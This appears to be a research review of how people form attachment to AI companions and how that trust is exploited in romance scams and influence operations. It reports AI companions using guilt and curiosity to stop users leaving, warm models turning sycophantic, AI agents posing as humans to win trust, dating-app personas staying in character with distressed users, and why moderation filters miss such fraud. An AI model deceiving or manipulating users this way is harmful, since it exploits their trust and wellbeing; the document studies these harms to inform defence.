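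Suspicion about a chatbot's motives seems to matter more than knowing that it is a chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. A foreign operator therefore has more reason to hide who is behind the chatbot than to hide that people are talking to a chatbot.

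Only a few of these experiments offer evidence on whether an existing relationship with AI makes people easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were persuaded more, whichever side it argued, while frequent users of AI were persuaded less. In the eight-week experiment, the hidden slant had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who had come to trust the assistant beforehand, compared with 0.021 on the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

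## Experiments on how attachment to AI forms

Researchers studying how attachment to an assistant forms must first define attachment. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) borrows four signs from psychologists' work on infants and their caregivers. An attached person tries to stay close, suffers when separated, turns to the other for comfort, and gains enough security from the bond to get on with the rest of life.

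De Freitas finds all four signs in users of AI companions, though the evidence for the last is thin. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology in the survey. Only a pet ranked higher. But people who keep using Replika are the ones it suits, so finding out whether a companion's behaviour causes the bond requires a randomised experiment.

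### A dial for warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on how attachment to AI forms with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and took an interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

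The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal state at that point. A steering vector v is another list of the same length, and the researchers add some multiple of it to the state h:

h' = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added to h. Suppose one number in h is 2.0 and the matching number in v is 0.4. At λ = 0.5 the number in h becomes 2.2, and at λ = −1 it becomes 1.6. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from coldest to warmest. To find v, the researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of friendly and distant replies. They adjusted v until adding it made the friendly replies more probable and subtracting it made the distant ones more probable.

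A system prompt can also make a model warmer, but users can override it during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through, models with prompts shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Turning up the friendliness dial also increased sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. If people grew fonder of a warm version, that may be partly because it agreed with them.

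### Four weeks of conversation

Of the 3,534 people, 2,028 signed up for the longer trial, talking to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each trial, random assignment determined how warm the model was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics. Assignment to the trials themselves was not random, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence than comparisons between warm and cold versions.

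The table gives the difference between the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0) in the longer trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.40 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
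| Finding it likeable | +5.44 |
| Relying on it | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |

This is good evidence that a model's manner can cause attachment, because the assignment was random and few people dropped out. The attachment was mostly mild. Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress", but they measured it by asking people how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Participants earned £12 an hour, so some may have been sad to lose the money, though this would apply equally to the warm and cold groups.

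Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, about λ = 0.5, and was lower at λ = 1, where the model's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become friendlier by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched λ = 0.28, not far below the peak. A hostile operator would therefore gain little by building an extremely affectionate companion, since an ordinary assistant already has much of the warmth that produces the most attachment.

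After using a warm version for five to ten minutes a day for a month, ordinary members of the public said that AI seemed more conscious (by 11 points) and were slightly more inclined to believe that it really was (by 4.9 points), though most still didn't believe it. A single session had no such effect on belief. The change was in the same direction as Blake Lemoine's belief about LaMDA, but much smaller.

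### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. Someone may love a new phone game for a week and still open it on every bus journey two months later, although it now bores them. In severe addictions, people go on wanting something that gives them little pleasure and does them serious harm.

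Kirk and colleagues found signs of a mild separation. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points because people found the warm versions less engaging than at first and the cold ones more engaging. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week.

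Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. They may have been sad simply because something was ending, which people can feel even about things they enjoy less than they used to. People who had used a warm version for a month were more likely to say they would seek out AI companionship in future, which is stronger evidence of wanting. After a single session, the model's warmth made no significant difference to people's answers.

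The researchers also tested behavior by letting participants choose at the end between finishing at once and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. In total, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after one session. Participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version too. Almost 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

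For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency. The classification depends on the direction of each person's trend and not its size, so it could include people whose ratings barely moved, and it doesn't show that 23% were becoming addicted. The comparison between versions is more informative. The pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who talked to a warm version than among those who talked to a cold one, or one extra person in every 23. The difference was about nine points, or one in 11, between people who discussed their feelings with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

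These findings also suggest a flaw in how developers train assistants. Human raters usually judge single replies or short conversations, where a warm model is most appealing. A developer who follows their ratings may train a friendlier model than users would choose after a month, even if nobody intended to make users attached.

### What people were willing to share

People were comfortable confiding in every version. Their agreement that they felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts averaged 68.2 out of 100, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. The warm versions raised comfort by only about 2.5 points. The topic mattered more. People who discussed their emotional lives scored 6.7 points higher than those who discussed politics, and that gap more than doubled over the month.

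This supports the earlier suspicion that people will confide in an assistant without being attached to it. A thief who wants compromising material would gain more from the transcripts of a plain assistant that people consult about their marriages than from those of an affectionate one they use for recipes. But the researchers asked how comfortable people felt, and did not count the secrets they told. The participants also knew they were in a university study, and might be warier of an unknown app or more careless with a familiar one.

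Memory made little difference. Half of the participants used a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the other half, but found it no more likeable, engaging or helpful, and saw it as only slightly more of a friend, by three points. Even without memory, warm models seemed to participants to remember them better than cold ones did, so friendliness may create much of the impression of being known. Personal information also added little in the *Science* experiment on political persuasion, though longer memories might matter more.

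### Comfort, loneliness and health

Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). People who talked about their feelings for four weeks ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have spent on something more useful.

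Other experiments found that companions can help people. According to De Freitas's review, talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. In a six-week study, students who used a companion designed for wellbeing did better than students without it. In a survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. De Freitas ran several of the studies in the review, including the main one on loneliness.

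The relief from loneliness is real but short-lived. It recurred over a week of daily use without building up. In another experiment, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. These findings are compatible with the null result from Kirk and colleagues, who measured health after a month in a cross-section of the public, many of whom were presumably not lonely at the start. Linthicum and colleagues list further possible benefits, such as practising social skills where mistakes matter little, and regard the overall effect on users as an open question.

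A hostile operator might only need to offer users a few minutes of relief, because people return to whatever comforts them, even if they are no happier a year later.

### ChatGPT, Character.AI and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

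The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all of them, whichever condition they were in. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among those who trusted the chatbot and found it socially attractive. These are correlations, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

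This trial found no effect on attachment, whereas Kirk and colleagues found clear effects. Differences in size and design may explain this. This trial had about 330 people for each kind of voice, while Kirk and colleagues had about 800 each for the warm and cold versions. An engaging voice also changes how a reply sounds, while the steering vector changed what the model said about itself and its interest in the user. Neither trial found that a friendlier manner made a difference to health or loneliness.

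A month is short compared with how long some people keep an AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first were more likely to use it for companionship and to confide in it later, but those who had confided more at first did not go on to use it more intensively. If this holds generally, frequent use leads people to confide, and an operator who wants their secrets would first have to get them to use the companion often.

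Few of these relationships changed much. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the share who described a supportive companion rose from 40.2% to 42.3%, and the share who described a romantic partner rose from 3.3% to 3.6%. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

Sustained use went with lower wellbeing, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. This link is statistically significant but very small. People one standard deviation higher in intensity of use were 0.17 standard deviations lower in time with others, and each standard deviation less of that time went with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplied together, these figures give a difference in wellbeing of about 0.024 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have turned to Character.AI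 because they were already unhappy or seeing less of their friends. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, so their later wellbeing is unknown.

### When users say goodbye

Some companion apps pressure users who try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), researchers collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six apps, each after only four exchanges. More than a third of the replies were manipulative. Some told the user it was too soon to go or hinted at something the user would miss. Others complained of neglect, demanded an answer, or described holding the user back by force.

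| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37.4% average excludes Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing app. Flourish shows that a companion can do without these tactics. The audit can't show whether the other companies asked for such replies or their models learned them in training, but companies that earn more when people stay longer have little reason to remove them.

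In an experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral farewell, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it made them feel guilty, they stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

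These tactics worked without an established bond. In a follow-up experiment, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It was also the safest for the company, because in a last experiment guilt-inducing or forceful farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, but this appeal to curiosity did not. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell when asked. Curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceived an intention to manipulate, so suspicion offers some protection, as it did in the experiments on political persuasion.

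De Freitas also suggests why guilt might work on people who are attached. A companion that acts hurt appeals to the user's wish to look after others, so leaving means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning somebody who seems to need help. This is plausible, and the Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy that "died" if neglected, suggests that people easily feel responsible for a machine. But guilt explained none of the extra time in the experiment. De Freitas could reply that people feel little obligation to a companion they met 15 minutes ago. He predicts that the tactics will work better on people with a stronger bond. An experiment could test this by first building the bond, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then varying the farewell.

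### Bonds without a hostile operator

In all of these studies, the attachment came from ordinary or commercial design. The companies wanted to keep customers, and the researchers wanted to measure what happened. No one tried to isolate participants from their friends, asked them for secrets on behalf of a third party, or threatened to say goodbye in order to extract money. The results therefore show the attachment an operator could start with before trying to exploit it.

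The experiments by Kirk and colleagues could understate the danger, because they studied a cross-section of adults, limited conversations to a few minutes and monitored participants' welfare, while a fraudster can pick out the loneliest users and talk to them for hours a day. They could also overstate it, because participants were paid to come back every weekday, and an operator who can't pay users would lose many of them before they became attached. These experiments did not include hidden persuasion. The eight-week experiment with a slanted assistant did, but it did not measure attachment, so it can't show whether people who become attached to a chatbot do what it asks.

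Researchers can hardly expose volunteers to real exploitation, so some are looking for other methods. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon project on how people become attached to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The team is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and building simulated users who talk to chatbots over long periods. By November 2026, it had announced plans but no results. The court documents should show how some relationships went wrong, but they leave out the far more numerous ones that never led to legal action. Simulated users would let researchers test a hostile chatbot without hurting anyone and see what it says after months of conversation, but they are poor evidence of how a lonely person would feel.

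## Whether emotional trust turns into compliance

The experiments on attachment measured how people felt about an AI and, at most, whether they would keep chatting a little longer, but a fraudster needs victims to hand over money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues ran a harmless version of romance-baiting, in which an AI posing as a person spent a week gaining people's trust and then asked them to install an app. They also interviewed people who had worked in real romance-baiting scams.

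### A week of texting

Thirty-two volunteers from a university community and its wider networks began the experiment, and 22 finished it. Those who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, and most had a degree. Participants were paired with a human from the university and an AI agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but they expected to text two people and thought the study was about how people form relationships online.

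Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day with each partner on WhatsApp. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on fraudsters' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Participants also rated how much they trusted each partner.

Participants trusted the AI more than the other partner overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a difference at least this large would appear in about seven out of 1,000 such experiments. The difference was clearest on emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and on a sense of connection (p = 0.020). It was less certain on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076). Everyone rated both partners, so the result can't be due to one partner having more trusting participants.

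The AI may have gained this trust mainly by giving people more attention. Participants typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive".

The participants believed they were trusting a human, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are knowingly attached to an AI. It is also unclear how completely the deception worked. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, and one participant did ask the AI about its replies and accept its explanation that it was typing between work projects. But random guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so participants had evidently noticed some difference between the partners. A few may have suspected the truth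 and carried on anyway.

### Ten people and four people

The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten of 22) to install its app, and the human persuaded 18% (about four of 22). Because the sample is so small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't publish a test of it. The right test depends on how many people installed only one of the two apps, which they don't report. The totals allow five values for that number. The last column shows how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if the partners were equally persuasive.

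| Installed only the human's app | Installed only the AI's app | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 1 | 7 | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% |
| 3 | 9 | 15% |
| 4 | 10 | 18% |

The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. So the evidence that people trusted the AI more is much stronger than the evidence that they were more willing to do what it asked.

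The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and gave different reasons. The participants, mostly graduates, might simply have found the productivity app more useful. The researchers could have ruled this out by having each partner recommend each app to half of the participants.

Ten of the 32 people who started the experiment withdrew, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to a lack of time or interest, not to any harm. The withdrawals probably make both success rates look higher, but they don't obviously favour either partner, since everyone had both an AI and a human partner. If none of the ten would have installed anything, the success rates among everyone who started would be 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. These lower rates are a better guide to what share of the people who reply to a first message a fraudster could catch.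 The higher rates may be more accurate for the targets who remain after a fraudster has dropped the unpromising ones.

The human partners had only six hours of training over two days, while workers in a scam compound may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that real fraudsters would probably have done better. The experiment therefore suggests that an AI can win more trust than a briefly trained beginner, but not that it can outdo a professional. Both models in the experiment are now obsolete, however, and a current model might also do better.

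People would also be much more willing to install a free app during a university study than to invest their savings. Gressel and colleagues warn against reading the 46% as a forecast of how many people would lose money. They don't report whether the people who trusted the AI most were the ones who installed its app, so the experiment can't establish that trust caused the compliance.

### Inside the scam compounds

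Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and for safety they took notes instead of recording the interviews. This is probably the best access available to such places, but the sample favours people who got out.

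The scam has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call Hook, Line and Sinker. Workers first send large numbers of messages and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then spend weeks or months building a relationship with those who remain. Finally, they pass each victim to a senior specialist, who introduces a fake investment platform and often lets the victim withdraw some early "profits" before pressing for larger sums.

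In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist almost entirely of text conversations. The figure comes from that division alone, although the paper's abstract presents it as true of scam labour in general. There is better evidence for the broader pattern of dividing the work among staff, since 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic handover of victims between workers.

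The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. One worker who spoke no English said it was "all ChatGPT now". Managers feared surveillance by the Chinese government and told workers to avoid Chinese models. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as having one worker use an LLM to answer several victims at once.

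Nobody reported that AI was running the whole trust-building stage, let alone the whole fraud. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Insiders also considered the final stage too important to automate, since one mistake could waste weeks of work. That stage requires improvisation and quick responses when a victim hesitates.

Gressel and colleagues think full automation is inevitable as models get cheaper and police put more pressure on the compounds. That is too confident for the final stage, which they say elsewhere in the paper will probably still be handled by humans. It is more plausible for the earlier conversations, and cases from 2026 show how far their automation has gone.

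### Dating frauds in 2026

In the autumn of 2025, fraudsters were still using AI mostly for things they already did. *Scam operations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the scam networks OpenAI banned that year used ChatGPT mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media content. OpenAI also estimates that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out.

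OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Cambodian operation that had automated more of the work. The operation targeted Indonesian men with adverts for a fake dating and escort service. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted. It then sent him to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers and automated replies continued the conversation. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment. The mentor was a human who used ChatGPT to write and translate the messages.

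The compounds divide the work in the same way, using AI at the beginning and a human when money comes up. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. However, its evidence comes mainly from what the fraudsters typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims of making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI also believes targeted adverts did much to attract victims, so the operation's success can't all be credited to the chatbot.

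OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another network in Cambodia that used dating personas to build trust before offering fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold. The network still used forced labour alongside AI. Its staff also used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape.

A network of more than 20 dating apps came much closer to full automation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a China-based studio ran the apps for American users and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which ran on Claude and talked with at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make the apps seem genuine by making video calls and following users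 on social media. Another company's model suggested replies for these paid workers to send.

The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of at most 94 for each person they talked to. That is about seven a day, enough for a running conversation. The studio could automate so much because users paid for messages, buying coins when their allowance ran out. It only had to keep people interested enough to buy more coins, so it didn't need a skilled human to persuade anyone to make a large investment.

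Anthropic doesn't report how much users spent or how many grew attached to a persona. The case shows that AI can hold deceptive romantic conversations with tens of thousands of people, but it doesn't show that those people would have given away all their money if a persona had asked.

Scammers also use AI to generate or enhance pictures and videos of fake dating candidates. *Fauxmantic Overtures* (Le Roux, 2026) describes how such candidates on social media led people to 26 dating sites focused on older users. Graphika, the research company that published the report, found little use of generative AI in romance scams in 2025 but has seen more since.

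### Why friendly talk is hard to flag

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether moderation filters, which scan messages for harmful content, would detect romance-baiting. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering the first two stages of the fraud, because for ethical reasons they did not want to send victims' real messages to outside companies. Human experts reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers ran the conversations through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google.

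None of the filters identified any of the conversations as fraud. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's 2% and Google's 1.6%, but the researchers checked what had triggered the flags and found that all of them were mistakes. For example, one sender wrote that they were rooting for the other person's awkwardness, and a filter classified the message as harassment.

These messages are hard to filter because they are harmless in themselves. A fraudster who asks whether someone has eaten lunch may use the same words as a spouse. The conversation is fraudulent because the sender has a false identity and plans to ask for money later, but neither fact appears in the text. A filter strict enough to block affectionate messages from fraudsters would also block them between real couples. If a human then asks for the money on another app, the company that supplied the model may never see anything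 suspicious.

Detection may still be possible despite these results. OpenAI's and Google's filters look for content such as abuse and threats rather than fraud, and they also missed all the cruder tax scams the researchers tried. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of those. All three checked messages one at a time. A system that examined whole conversations might detect that intimacy was growing unusually fast or that the talk kept returning to wealth.

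Victims also can't rely on the model to disclose that it is an AI. The researchers instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human, then asked them directly, in several ways, whether they were an AI. No model disclosed it in 300 attempts. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the dating apps suggest that the problem remained in April 2026. Anthropic found that Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges the company sampled, even in some where a user disclosed a serious illness or acute distress and the model's own reasoning had mentioned the harm.

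The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary AI companion, and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. Anthropic still found the network and banned its accounts. A provider can look across thousands of accounts for patterns that a filter that checks one message at a time will miss, but only if the fraudsters use a model it hosts rather than one they have downloaded.

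### Warm models and false beliefs

A friendly manner may also change what a model tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with correct answers.

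| Subject of the questions | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

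Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which is good evidence that the warmth caused the damage. The warm models generally kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who relied on those tests would miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

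Kirk and colleagues found the same link between friendliness and agreement using a different method, a steering experiment. Together, the two studies suggest that an ordinary companion could help a propagandist who has no access to it. If a user hears a false story elsewhere and repeats it to a warm companion while upset, the companion is more likely to confirm it.

Someone who controls the companion can instruct it to lie, so the loss of accuracy hardly matters to them. Ibrahim and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, not what anybody came to believe. They note that messages combining a factual question, a false belief and an emotional disclosure may be rare in practice. The trade-off may also be avoidable, since a developer could train a model on examples of kind but honest disagreement.

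### The missing political test

No published experiment appears to test directly whether people attached to an AI are easier to persuade of political falsehoods. Several studies include some of the elements such a test would need.

Kirk and colleagues came close to testing whether emotional trust turns into compliance, because half the people in their month-long trial discussed British politics with a warmer or colder model. But their main results don't include any change in political views, and the models weren't instructed to win people over to one side.

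The eight-week experiment with a slanted assistant measured political views and trust, but not attachment. Trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before the main experiment began. The assistant appeared to have a larger effect on people who trusted it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

Two other results from Velez and colleagues suggest that persuasion does not require a relationship. The open conversation that moved opinion so much was with a chatbot inside the final survey, not with the assistant participants had been using for 12 weeks. Earlier, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with their usual assistant and had secretly instructed some of the assistants to present it favourably. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was less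 than half that of the open conversation, but the comparison is rough because the topics and instructions were different.

There is better evidence that distrust weakens persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a preprint of the experiment on ChatGPT's perceived bias, reports that the stronger of two treatments lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, but their general trust in AI by only 0.10. However, reducing someone's trust in a chatbot's neutrality is not the opposite of making them fond of it, because a user could love a companion chatbot and still doubt its political views.

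The romance-baiting experiment doesn't show whether emotional trust changes beliefs either, because people can install an app as a favour to a friend without changing their minds about anything. In political persuasion, facts worked better than the sympathetic listening that participants liked in the AI partner. Attachment might still matter in ways that a short political conversation can't reveal, for instance by keeping someone talking for months or making them reluctant to check a claim.

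A direct test would randomly assign people to use a warm or a cold model for several weeks, as in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Half of each group would then hear a false political claim from the model they had been using, and the other half would hear it from an unfamiliar one. The researchers would fully correct the claim afterwards. If attachment makes people easier to mislead, the familiar model's advantage in persuading people should be larger in the warm group. Because warmth also makes models more agreeable, all the models would have to argue for the claim in the same words.

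Such a test would need many people if the persuasion were subtle. In the eight-week experiment, the difference between people who did and did not trust the assistant was 0.039 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.044, inferred from the p-value. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size would require a standard error of about 0.014. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about (0.044 / 0.014)² ≈ 10 times as many participants, or roughly 25,000. An openly persuasive conversation has a much larger effect, so a study of whether attachment adds to that effect could probably be smaller.

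## Influence operations that used AI assistants

Unlike researchers running an experiment, propagandists have to find their own audience. Since 2024, the companies that run AI assistants have published accounts of some who tried. In May 2024 OpenAI disclosed five campaigns from China, Iran, Israel and Russia, most of which used its models for simple jobs such as writing and translating posts, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. The cases from 2026 are more elaborate, and one operation spread far enough to draw official denials. But the assistants mostly did ordinary office work, and none of the operations depended on anyone's attachment to an AI.

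### How developers find an operation

A social network usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic points out that an AI developer may see it earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets and writing material. But the developer can't see what happens after the material leaves the assistant, so its investigators need public posts, news reports and other companies' data to find out.

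A single request rarely reveals an influence operation. Someone in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising a minister, and used the same method to advertise shops. Investigators therefore look for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" (OpenAI, 2025). One suspicious pattern is a user who writes instructions in Simplified Chinese, asks for comments in the voice of ordinary Americans, and connects through a VPN, which hides the user's location. Operators can also reveal themselves through carelessness, as some Iranian propagandists did when they opened accounts using VPNs and foreign phone numbers but then told Claude where they worked.

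Investigators then try to match the assistant's output to published text. Identical text on X connects a private account to a public persona, which may lead to other personas. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one customer because the sites shared hosting. They had also published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. At a company event, OpenAI investigators described using AI agents to help find suspicious patterns.

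When an AI company finds an influence operation using its assistant, it bans the accounts, passes technical details to other firms and sometimes publishes a report. A typical report gives the likely country of origin, sample posts, what the assistant did and how far the material spread. Readers can look up the posts but can't check the private conversations that connect them to an operator. The reports also omit how many suspected operations the company investigated without publishing and how often it banned innocent customers, so readers can't work out from them how common such misuse is.

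### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo now works on OpenAI's investigations team. "Breakout" means that material spreads beyond the community where the operators planted it.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no breakout |
| 2 | Several platforms with no breakout, or one platform with breakout |
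| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream media |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The scale measures spread rather than belief, so a forged recording that a minister denounces on television can score higher than a rumour that 10,000 people quietly accept. Companies also have to use judgement when they rate operations, and Anthropic's ratings sometimes seem too high. It put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the videos spread beyond the accounts that carried them, which seems closer to Category Two.

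### Comments about data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. OpenAI thinks the people behind one campaign, "Data Center Bandwagon", worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and make images blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories.

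They also targeted Chinese people abroad. When they asked for comments insulting Li Ying, a prominent dissident, the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. In another scheme, they posed as Chinese immigrants in messages meant to get a former Chinese police officer living in the US to speak about the failures of American policy.

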